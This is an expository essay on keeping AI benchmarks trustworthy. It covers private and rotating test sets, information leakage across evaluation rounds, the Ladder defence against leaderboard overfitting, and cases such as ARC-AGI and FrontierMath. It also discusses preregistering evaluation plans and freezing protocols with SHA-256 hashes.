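Suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks private and draws one after the developer has finished. The developer's best plan is to maximise its average score over every task that might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If the developer thinks there may be medical tasks, it will put some work into medicine, even if the evaluator has only maths and coding tasks.

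Developers prepare more broadly here more because the tasks are secret than because they are drawn at random. A developer who cares only about its expected score would prepare the same way for one task drawn from a private set of 200 as for all 200. Drawing a few tasks at a time matters when the evaluator repeats the test.

### What the developer has to believe

For a single draw, Truong and colleagues prove that

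loss ≤ 4 × B × TV.

The loss is how far the developer's model falls short of the best model for society, and B is the largest possible difference between two models on one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' real importance. TV is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose maths, coding and medicine matter equally, but the developer expects the test to be half maths and half coding. TV is then 1/3 and the bound is 1.33 × B. The loss can't exceed B anyway, so the bound gives no information when TV is above 0.25, as it is here. Tightening one step of the proof reduces the factor of 4 in the bound to 2, but the bound still gives no information when TV is above 0.5. In this example the developer ignores medicine altogether, and hiding the tasks has achieved nothing.

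The result therefore depends mainly on what the developer believes about the hidden tasks. A developer who has taken an evaluator's tests for years may have narrow and accurate beliefs. The model also assumes that the developer cares only about its expected score and can build whichever AI model maximises it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always possible to measure developers' beliefs.

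They also ran a simulation. They used 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, to construct 400 tasks that draw on eight underlying skills. The simulated evaluator knew of only four skills, which covered 90 tasks. When it published its tasks, the benefit to society stayed low no matter how many it published. When it hid them, the benefit rose as the developer knew of more skills and had more tasks to practise on. The benefit approached the maximum when the developer knew of all eight skills. The simulated developer follows the theory's assumptions, so the simulation checks the mathematics but is not evidence about real companies.

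### How repeated rounds use up a hidden set

A score on one task is too noisy for a leaderboard, so the evaluator has to draw more tasks and repeat the test as new models appear. In this repeated game, the developer sees the tasks after each round. To calculate how quickly this reduces the benefit of secrecy, Truong and colleagues assume that the developer knows every task in the universe and starts with beliefs that match the tasks' importance. After the developer has seen m tasks from a universe of N, its beliefs have moved by at most m/(m + N), which we can call the leakage fraction.

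Suppose an evaluator holds 200 of 1,000 possible tasks. A model's scores on individual tasks range from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation σ of 0.2. If the evaluator draws k of its H tasks, the standard error of the average score is √(σ²/k × (H − k)/(H − 1)). The table shows a year of monthly rounds.

| Tasks drawn each month (invented data) | Standard error of a monthly score | Leakage fraction after 12 months | Share of the 200 tasks seen by then |
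|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.11 | 46% |
| 30 | 0.034 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.55 | Nearly 100% |

With 10 tasks a month, the 95% interval extends 12 points to each side, which is too wide to compare leading models. With 100 tasks, it extends about 3 points, but the developer has seen almost the whole set within a few months. The last column assumes the evaluator keeps reusing the same 200 tasks. It is not part of the theory, but it may be the most useful column in practice, because a developer can memorise any task it has seen.

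The theory's bound on the loss is 4 × B times the leakage fraction. That is 0.43 × B for 10 tasks a month and 2.2 × B for 100, and the second figure is more than twice the largest possible loss. The bound is loose, and the leakage fraction is better for comparing plans than for predicting how much harm a leak will do. The paper also has a formula for the best number of tasks per round. If the evaluator corrects a tenth of its test each round, the formula gives two tasks, with a standard error of 0.14. The formula adds the squared error of the score to the leakage fraction as if the two were equally bad, and few evaluators would agree to that.

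One option is to run fewer, larger rounds. A single yearly test of 120 tasks has the same leakage fraction as twelve monthly tests of 10 tasks, and its standard error is only 0.012. However, it uses up somewhat more of the set (60%, because no task repeats), and a model released just after the test would not get a score for a year.

Renewing the test also limits leakage. In each round of the repeated game, the evaluator can look for gaps in its test, for example through users' reports of failures, and shift a share ρ of the test toward them. What the developer learned earlier then goes out of date, and the leakage fraction levels off at k/(k + ρN). With 10 tasks a month and ρ = 0.1, that is about 0.09, whereas without renewal the fraction would reach 0.38 after five years. Replacing old items with new ones of the same kind stops developers from memorising answers, but it doesn't have this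 effect because they still learn which kinds of task to expect. New kinds of task take work to add, and Truong and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### Learning the answers from the scores

A developer who receives enough scores can fit a model to hidden answers without seeing them. This problem is familiar from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions where participants see the test questions but not the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack. A participant submits many sets of random answers to the same yes/no questions, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and then answers each question with the majority answer among the kept sets. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 submissions, the combined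 answers should score about 57%, while the same method would still score 50% on new questions.

Kaggle limited how often people could submit, rounded the scores, and kept some of the hidden answers for a final ranking after the competition. Rounding did little, because Kaggle rounded to the fifth decimal place and the attack works with much coarser scores. Limiting submissions works better, but the possible inflation grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers, so halving the inflation means allowing a quarter as many submissions. A separate final set is a good solution for a competition with an end date, but not for a permanent leaderboard, which has no final ranking.

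Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the site publishes a new score only if it beats the same participant's best so far by at least a set margin. It rounds the published score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it shows the old best again. For example, if the margin is 2 points and a participant's best score is 92%, they will see 92% whether their next submission scores 93% or 60%. Participants therefore can't use small random differences in score to guide later submissions.

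Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes √k ten times larger, but the cube root of log(k) only about 1.26 times larger. A practical version replaces the fixed margin with one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In simulations of the attack, Kaggle's method soon gave badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's stayed close to the truth. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when it isn't needed.

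A participant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 follow-up, concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable, but that the number of hidden answers it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If Chatbot Arena had used the Ladder, a developer with 27 private variants would have learned much less about which was best, but would still have collected visitors' questions. The Ladder is also a poor fit for a behavioural profile, because readers need to know if a new version refuses fewer harmful requests than the last, and the Ladder would keep showing the old, better score.

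An evaluator can also design a benchmark to help detect when a model has been exposed to the answer key. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) proposes deliberately capping the accuracy that a model can reach without such exposure. For example, half the items could have two correct answers, with the key accepting only one, chosen at random. A model with no exposure to the key could then expect at most 75%, and a score well above that would suggest that the key had leaked or that someone had fitted a model to it through repeated submissions. The drawback is extra noise in every score.

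### Private sets in use

ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning benchmarks, combines several of these measures. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* sets out the testing policy. Anyone can use the public tasks. The foundation ranks competition entries on a private set that very few people can access. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which is not fully private because testing a closed model means sending the tasks to its developer's computers. The foundation requires each developer to agree not to keep the tasks, but admits that some may leak anyway. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

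It also tracks the gap between models' scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows, developers may have started to fit their models to the semi-private tasks too. Other evaluators could easily copy this check, but it isn't conclusive, because the gap also narrows when a model scores close to 100% on both.

Protecting the test set can mean going without a result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention for the model. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL, by default accepts a model only if its developer's models have never received the prompts before. The company makes exceptions for major launches, but greys out those entries and notes the risk of overfitting. The rule limits exposure well, but it makes it hard to compare a developer's new model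 with its previous one, which is often the comparison readers want.

Even a private test set that never leaks can lose its value. An ARC puzzle is a grid of numbers, each standing for a colour. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a model that used the correct colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model must have learned them from ARC material in its training data. The public tasks would have been enough for that, so this doesn't show that private tasks leaked. According to the organisers, the private tasks were too similar to the public ones, so a model trained on enough similar puzzles could do well on both. They couldn't tell whether developers had trained models this way deliberately.

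*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the latest version, concludes that private tasks must differ in kind from anything public. This makes the public tasks much less useful to outsiders, who can no longer use them to judge the private set, and it weakens the comparison between the two sets. When the foundation verifies an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a difference of up to 3 points between public and semi-private scores. On ARC-AGI-3, where the two sets differ more in difficulty, it accepts up to 15 points, which could hide a good deal of overfitting.

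### Whether private tests stay useful for longer

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for features that prevent this. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores by its standard error and converted the result into an index. By this index, 29 were highly saturated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own.

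A study of 60 benchmarks found no meaningful difference between private and public ones, and concluded that hiding test data does not appear to prevent saturation. But only four of the benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation from 50% to 25%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of those four were saturated, which would match or exceed the 50% rate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence either way, and could easily miss a large benefit.

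Saturation is also a different problem from distortion. A private benchmark will saturate if models really become good at its tasks, even if its scores were accurate all along. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly and rotating hidden subsets, which is consistent with both the repeated game and the experience with ARC.

### Publishing the design and hiding the items

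In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators should publish a benchmark's design but keep its content private. They cite the SAT, the American college admission test, as an example to follow. The College Board keeps its active questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST similarly keeps the images in its face recognition tests secret but publishes its protocols and reports, including analyses of demographic bias. NIST also has no commercial stake in the results, unlike Scale AI, which sells training data to the kind of company it tests.

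They point out a limit to the comparison with the SAT. Students forget most of the questions they see, but an evaluator who tests a closed model has to send the developer the full text of every item, and the developer could store it. The case for the compromise also rests on economic theory and a few examples, none of which fits it completely. Nobody has compared otherwise similar benchmarks with and without the compromise.

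Truong and colleagues would also hide the marking rule and the formula for combining scores, which they count as content. They point to Chatbot Arena, whose public rating formula gives developers something to optimise. Hiding them seems a mistake in most cases, because both can change the results. Changing a parser moved one model's score by 36 points in Verma's test, and the choice of formula could put any of the invented models A, B and C first. If they are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator chose them after seeing the results. The evaluator can publish both and still hide the answers. An LLM judge is more difficult, because a developer with an exact copy can train against it indefinitely. The evaluator could publish the rubric and the judge's agreement with human graders, then release the exact prompt after the round ends.

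The compromise also gives up part of the benefit described in *Strategic Evaluation*. A narrow private test leads developers to spread their effort broadly only while they think the test may be broader than it is, and they would learn otherwise from an honest description of its design. It is better to publish the design and broaden the test than to keep developers guessing with a vague description, because buyers then wouldn't know what the scores measured.

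### What secrecy hides

Computer security has a long tradition of distrusting secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system. They accept that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on it because it creates false confidence and keeps out people who might find faults. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't rule out private test items, since ciphers also have secret keys. But a key is easy to replace if it leaks, and test items should be too.

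FrontierMath shows how long faults can last in a private test. The research organisation Epoch AI announced this benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept nearly all of the problems private. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The next month, Epoch AI released a new version, described on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the original 350. Only 12 of the remaining 338 are public.

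Public benchmarks have serious faults too, and publishing the items helps only if people check them. SWE-bench Verified was public for eighteen months before OpenAI published its audit. Still, anyone who doubts a score on a public benchmark can read the items, while people who doubted FrontierMath had to wait for Epoch AI to check its own work.

A private test may also be less private for some developers than for others. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI needed the company's permission to disclose it publicly. A statement from Epoch AI's side in the forum discussion *FrontierMath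 was funded by OpenAI* describes the agreement not to train on the material as verbal.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI can check by comparing how much the scores of OpenAI's models and other models drop on the 50 problems whose solutions it withheld. But a score of 50% on 50 problems has a standard error of 7 points, so this check could detect only a large difference. ARC Prize Foundation avoids the issue by giving sponsors no access to its private sets. It also discloses its donors and has an outside academic panel review its methods, though not each result.

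Security researchers often report a new flaw to the software's maker first and publish it after a delay, and evaluators can delay publication in a similar way. For the invented test of models A, B and C, the evaluator could publish the design, the grader and 20 extra sample items for each behaviour, and keep the 200 scored items private. Each year it could pick 50 of the 200 at random, publish them with every model's answers, and write replacements. A hash published at the start would let outsiders confirm that these were the original items. Because the choice is random, the published items are a fair sample of the private ones. If outsiders find faults in 5 of the 50, about 10% of the remaining items are probably faulty, give or take 8 points, and readers can take this into account when judging that year's scores.

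## Registering the plan before results exist

Preregistration limits an evaluator's freedom to change the parser, the judge or the scoring weights after seeing how the models did, which keeping test items private doesn't do. The evaluator files a dated plan with a third party before running the test, and readers can later compare the published report with that plan. Two common registries are the Open Science Framework (OSF), which accepts plans of any length, and AsPredicted, which asks a few short questions.

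### How much an evaluator can choose

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 choices that can change the result of a behavioural test. They include the prompt, the parser, the judge, how often to retry a failed response, whether to drop outliers, how many answers to collect, and whether the model keeps its memory between trials. Most of the options are defensible, so an evaluator who chooses among them after seeing results can reach a preferred conclusion without noticing.

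Suppose an evaluator hopes to show that one model refuses more harmful requests than another, but the two refuse equally often. A single two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the evaluator's preferred model. If the evaluator tries up to 20 independent versions of the test and stops at the first success, the chance rises to about 40%. Versions that share the same items are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but it could still be many times 2.5%.

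Reruns are cheap enough to make this a practical danger. Vaccaro compares behavioural experiments on AI models with psychology experiments and conventional benchmarks. Psychologists have many choices, but they must recruit and pay more people for each new version of an experiment. Conventional benchmarks cost little to rerun, but their fixed items and scoring rules leave less to choose. Behavioural experiments on AI models offer as much choice as psychology, and another version takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can try many versions and leave the abandoned ones out of the published paper.

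Vaccaro showed how far the choices can move a result by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen just beforehand. The test crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the number and the truth, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On Vaccaro's scale, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from negative, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.

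Some of this spread is probably real. Anchoring may vary by model and by question, so an evaluator who reports a strong effect for one model on one question could be right about that case. But it would be wrong to present that effect as a fact about language models in general. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, so an evaluator who had tried all nine could pick three that agree and report a consistent finding "across three models". Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and doesn't claim to know whether language models anchor.

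### What to write in each field

Vaccaro's template is for behavioural experiments. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a broader protocol that also covers cases such as a company choosing between two products. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan at the end of the third phase and files a final report at the end of the sixth.

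The table shows how the evaluator could have filled in the main fields for the invented test of models A, B and C before running it.

| Field | Entry for the invented evaluation |
|---|---|
| Construct | Whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user objects without giving evidence; whether it admits ignorance; whether it refuses harmful requests |
| Hypotheses | A keeps correct answers more often than B. B admits ignorance more often than A. C refuses more harmful requests than A. |
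| Models | Exact version names, the interface used, and the dates of the run |
| Prompts and settings | Full text of every message, attached; no standing instructions; no tools; 2,000-token limit; default randomness |
| Grader | A parser, attached, reads whether the model kept its answer. An LLM judge, named by version, grades the other two behaviours with the attached rubric. |
| Exclusions | The script supplies the correct first answer, so no item drops out. It reruns an unreadable answer once, then counts it as a failure. |
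| Sample size | 200 items per behaviour, one run each, with no items added later |
| Analysis | All nine rates with standard errors; three two-sided tests at the 5% level with Holm's correction; no combined score |
| Trial runs | Three wordings of the user's objection, tried on Model B with 40 other items. B kept its answer 90%, 80% and 65% of the time. The evaluator chose the second wording as the most natural. |
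| Exploratory | Any other comparison between models, and any breakdown by subject |

PREP-Eval begins with the purpose of the evaluation, because the same error rate can be acceptable in one use and dangerous in another. Evaluators state who will use the result, what would count as a success, and how precise the estimates must be. In one worked example, Carro and colleagues rewrote a published study of GPT-3 as if it had followed their protocol. The study looked for prompts that make the model produce false statements. The reconstructed plan sets a target of more than 70% false completions, and the study reached 74%, compared with 30% for ordinary prompts. Nobody had registered a dated plan, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers chose 70% before they knew the result.

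An evaluator can register a plan without a hypothesis. Vaccaro points out that the plan can instead commit to an estimate and its margin of error. For a behavioural profile, the most useful commitment may be to publish every row, whatever the results.

"GPT-4" is too vague for the models field because the name covers several versions. Under Vaccaro's template, evaluators give the exact identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, and the date of access, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For an open-weight model, the evaluator should identify the exact weights and say whether they are compressed. The plan must include the prompts word for word, with any worked examples, because even small changes in formatting can alter the answers. It must also describe any LLM judge in the same detail as the models under test, and state what happens when the judge refuses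 to grade an answer.

Calculating the sample size in advance can show that a planned test is too weak. If C's true refusal rate is 86% and A's is 80%, a 200-item test would detect the difference only about 36% of the time, assuming the scores are independent. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 610 items. An evaluator who finds this out before the run can write more items or drop the hypothesis.

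The analysis field needs a correction because three tests give three chances of a false positive. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. In the invented results, A's 14-point lead in keeping correct answers and B's 26-point lead in admitting ignorance both pass easily. C's six-point lead over A in refusals has a p-value of about 0.11 and fails.

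Without a registration, the evaluator could replace that failed comparison with C's 16-point lead over B and not disclose the switch. Under the plan, the C–B comparison is labeled exploratory, so readers know that the evaluator noticed the difference after seeing the results and can ask how many other differences the evaluator examined. An exploratory finding can still be true, and this lead is large enough to remain significant after a correction for all nine possible comparisons.

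Of the fields in a registration, evaluators are most likely to leave out the record of trial runs. Someone who tried 15 prompts before registering one has done nothing wrong, but may have picked that prompt because it produced the expected pattern. Running it again on new items removes the part of the pattern that was due to luck. But if the prompt really does produce the pattern and the other 14 don't, only the list of trials will show that the pattern depends on the prompt.

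A plan can also contain choices, as long as it states the rule for making them. In Vaccaro's example, the evaluator runs a pilot and will add 500 tokens of context if accuracy is below 20%, or take harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%, since results at either extreme might not be informative. An evaluator who wants to know if a result holds across prompts can list all the prompts in advance and report them all. The same approach works for the 2,430 specifications: the evaluator can register the whole grid and the rule for summarising it, then run everything. Where reruns are cheap, this seems better than registering a single prompt, because the choice of prompt would still be arbitrary.

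### When the plan has to change

Both templates let evaluators deviate from the plan if they disclose and explain the change. A useful record gives the date, the original plan, the change, the reason, and which results the evaluator had already seen. The last item matters most because a bug fix made before the evaluator has seen any scores can't be an attempt to improve them. In that case, the evaluator can file a new dated version of the plan. If the evaluator has already seen scores, they should also report the results under both the original and the changed plan.

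Suppose the registered parser can't read 24 of Model C's 200 answers on the test of whether a model keeps a correct answer, because C puts its answer in an unusual format. Under the plan, these count as failures, so C scores 58%. The evaluator reads the 24 answers, finds that C kept its answer in all of them, and repairs the parser, which raises the score to 70%. The repair is right, but the report should give both figures. The evaluator should also run the new parser on A and B and have someone check a random sample of answers from each model. Otherwise, C benefits from a search for parsing errors that nobody did for A and B.

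If both versions lead to the same conclusion, as they do here (C comes last either way), readers can ignore the deviation. If they don't, the conclusion depends on a decision that the evaluator made after seeing the data, and the evaluator should state this next to the result. When the evaluator can't report both versions, for example because a provider withdrew a model halfway through the run, the evaluator has to note in the record what is missing.

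A company that follows a registered plan may have to report that its own product's gains were not statistically significant. In *AEGIX PULSE*, a company's test of its own product, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) registered an evaluation of a system that writes social-media posts, with 96 invented tasks and 1,440 verdicts from an LLM judge. Giving the system a profile of the customer's brand raised its score for brand consistency by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Giving it the original context during revisions raised another score by 0.29 points. Neither gain was statistically significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.12 and 0.24), and human reviewers did not consistently find the same effects as the judge. Zhao and colleagues still call the gains "encouraging", but they published the figures readers need to dispute that description. Their plan also ruled out tuning a later version on the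 same tasks and then presenting those tasks as new confirmation. Evaluators who keep revising a system or a test need this rule because a set of items can provide independent confirmation only once.

### Confirming a result on the next model

An evaluator can run a released model hundreds of times, register the procedure that worked, and then present a repeat of it as confirmation. Vaccaro's template includes a declaration that data collection hasn't begun, but this relies on the evaluator's honesty. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter method for research that uses language models to label data. (*P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant.) The researcher develops the procedure on current models and registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, then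 runs the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because the researcher had no access to that model when registering, they couldn't have tuned the prompts to it.

An outsider must be able to use the rule to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of invalid answers. Researchers should also state in the plan what happens if a company launches a new family.

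Thomas and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of consecutive days from food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, but a researcher promoting a diet might want that share to be higher. They counted a result as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

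The study covered 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with 11 configurations that varied the wording, the examples, the randomness and the number of items per prompt. Whenever a configuration produced a manipulated result, Thomas and colleagues checked whether it did so again on the next model released. In the peer-review task, 17 of 23 manipulated results (73.9%, 95% CI 54% to 88%) did not recur. In the food-diary task, 32 of 44 (72.7%, 95% CI 58% to 84%) did not.

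Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, after testing 14 of the models. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, was released six days later. Seven configurations had produced manipulated results on the model just before it, and six failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the interval for the share that failed runs from about 49% to 97%.

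In the food-diary task, 27% of manipulated results carried over to the next model, but 24% of all valid results (44 of 184) also reached the 53% threshold. With 100 pairs, a model can reach it through small random errors. A configuration that had "worked" once was hardly more likely than any other to work again, so the method removed nearly all the advantage of searching. But a registered test with such a loose threshold would still give a false result about a quarter of the time. In the peer-review task, 26% of manipulated results carried over, compared with a 12% rate of crossing the threshold among all results, so some configurations may push different models in the same direction.

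The method also worked reasonably well against a researcher who tries to beat it. When the researcher registered whichever configuration looked easiest to manipulate, at least 60% of manipulated results still failed to carry over. When the researcher allowed only one company's models, at least 50% failed, though some of those groups were very small. After Thomas and colleagues built real differences into the food-diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did. The median wait for a new model was 10 days. Waiting without registering would not have helped, because four of the six later models still gave a false result with at least one configuration.

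The study covers only models used as annotators, which label data about something else, on two tasks with two possible answers each. A later model can check an earlier one's label because a review from 2020 has the same author whichever model reads it. But an evaluator who wants to know how often Model A gives in to users can't learn that from Model D. The method could therefore test a general claim, such as that language models give in more often to users who claim expertise, but not a profile of A, B and C. For those three, the evaluator can write the scored items after registering the plan, so that nobody can have tried the models on them beforehand. The evaluator may still have fitted the prompts to the models.

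### What registration achieved in medicine and psychology

Medicine has used registration on a large scale for longer than any other field. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and, according to Vaccaro, now holds more than half a million entries. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 (8%) did. Registration is a plausible cause of the drop, but comparing two periods can't separate its effect from other changes, such as improvements in standard treatment that left less room for new drugs to show a benefit.

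Psychologists adopted registration after many of their findings failed to replicate. In a 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did, as Vaccaro recounts. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared ordinary psychology articles with *registered reports* in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis found support in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Registration can't explain the whole difference, because this format removes the journal's preference for positive results as well as the researchers' freedom to change the plan. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier ideas.

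Registration without a journal's commitment to publish, such as filing an AI evaluation plan on OSF, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower and their effects were no smaller. Vaccaro cites the paper as evidence that registration reduces both, but it found neither reduction.

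One reason may be that many researchers register badly and few readers check. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues looked up 323 published medical trials in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009). They found that 28% had no registration, 14% were registered only after the trial ended, and 12% were registered with a missing or unclear main outcome. Fewer than half were registered adequately, and 31% of those showed signs of a mismatch between the registered and published outcomes. Aline Claesen and colleagues found similar problems in psychology. In *Comparing Dream to Reality* (2021), they checked 27 early registered studies in a leading journal against their plans. Two studies followed their plans, one deviated but included a full disclosure, and the other 24 had at least one deviation that wasn't fully disclosed.

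These failures suggest that an evaluator should name someone outside the team who will compare the report with the plan. PREP-Eval adds a way to catch late registration. If a reviewer asks for even small changes to the plan before the run, an evaluator who has already secretly collected the data would have to start again to make them.

### Objections from machine learning

Registration is rare in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI conferences don't require it and that workshops on it at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 attracted few submissions. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered public records for 635 benchmarks and found no registration link for any of them. Some evaluations may still have been registered, because their public sources may not record such links. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security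 Institute has said it registers evaluations in advance, partly to work faster.

The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that registration made sense when experiments were expensive. When one costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to register, because expense no longer limits how many versions an evaluator can try. Horton and colleagues are right that cheap experiments are also cheap for others to repeat. But repeating the published version will usually give the published result, however many versions the evaluator discarded. Publishing the code has the same limitation. A sceptic would have to guess which other versions to try, and few reviewers have time to do that.

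Registration also takes work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said it added stress and lengthened projects but still recommended it overall. Carro and colleagues answer that most of this work moves to an earlier stage, where mistakes are easier to fix. They concede that their protocol doesn't suit evaluations with very short deadlines or routine tests with settled methods. A team that runs the same test on every new model could register it once and write a new plan only when the test changes.

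Registration still leaves room for exploration. An evaluator who finds something unexpected can report it as exploratory and then register a second study to confirm it, which is quick and cheap with AI models. Some researchers worry about losing such discoveries, since people have found many odd behaviours in AI models just by trying things. The greater risk may be that reviewers come to treat exploratory work as second-rate. Carro and colleagues advise against using their protocol for purely exploratory work.

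Models also change so quickly that a plan naming three versions may be out of date within weeks. The evaluator can instead register a rule for choosing models, as Thomas and colleagues do, and name a substitute in case a provider withdraws one. It is harder to plan for a new model that behaves in ways the registered parser or rubric wasn't designed for. The evaluator then has to deviate from the plan and report the results both with and without the change.

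A dishonest evaluator could register many plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes every registration public after a delay. Neither measure would stop someone who varied the plans enough or used several registries, but the registrations would leave dated evidence of the attempt.

### Developers can still train toward a registered test

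Registration restrains evaluators, but it does not stop developers from training toward a test. If Model A's developer has trained it on the items about admitting ignorance, its score will be just as inflated in a registered evaluation as in an unregistered one. The plan might also make the score look more trustworthy than it is.

This matters most when a company evaluates its own model. A plan binds the company only from the day the company files it, so readers still need to know how the company trained and chose the model. It could train on the test, pick the best of 27 variants, and only then register a plan and follow it exactly. Carro and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that registration lets the community "be sure" that such a company hasn't used questionable practices to make its model look better.

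An evaluator who doesn't want developers to see the prompts and the rubric can register the plan privately or share it only with trusted outsiders, as PREP-Eval allows. The evaluator can also publish the hypotheses, exclusions and analysis immediately, but only a hash of the items until the round ends. If A, B and C are fixed versions already released, publishing the prompts can't change their scores, though it can affect their successors' scores.

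## Freezing the protocol with a hash

Developers can use a public plan to prepare for the test, but if the plan is private, readers have to trust that the evaluator didn't change it. Publishing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, largely resolves this conflict because it commits the evaluator to the file's exact contents without revealing them. In a *hash-frozen protocol*, the evaluator publishes or timestamps the hashes of the plan and its files before the run.

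### How a hash works

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, which people write as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The only known way to recover a file from its hash is to guess files and hash each guess.

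An evaluator could still cheat if they could prepare two versions of a plan with the same hash, then reveal whichever suited the results. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) defines *collision resistance* as the property that finding two files with the same hash is infeasible. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly 11 billion years at a billion trillion attempts per second. After more than twenty years of looking for shortcuts, cryptographers can produce collisions only for weakened versions of SHA-256. As of 2026, the best practical attack works on a version with 35 of the 64 steps.

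Older hash functions do allow this kind of cheating. In 2007, Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a hash of a document that supposedly named the winner of the 2008 American presidential election. They had prepared 12 documents that named different winners but had the same hash under MD5, a broken hash function. They explained the trick themselves to warn people against relying on MD5.

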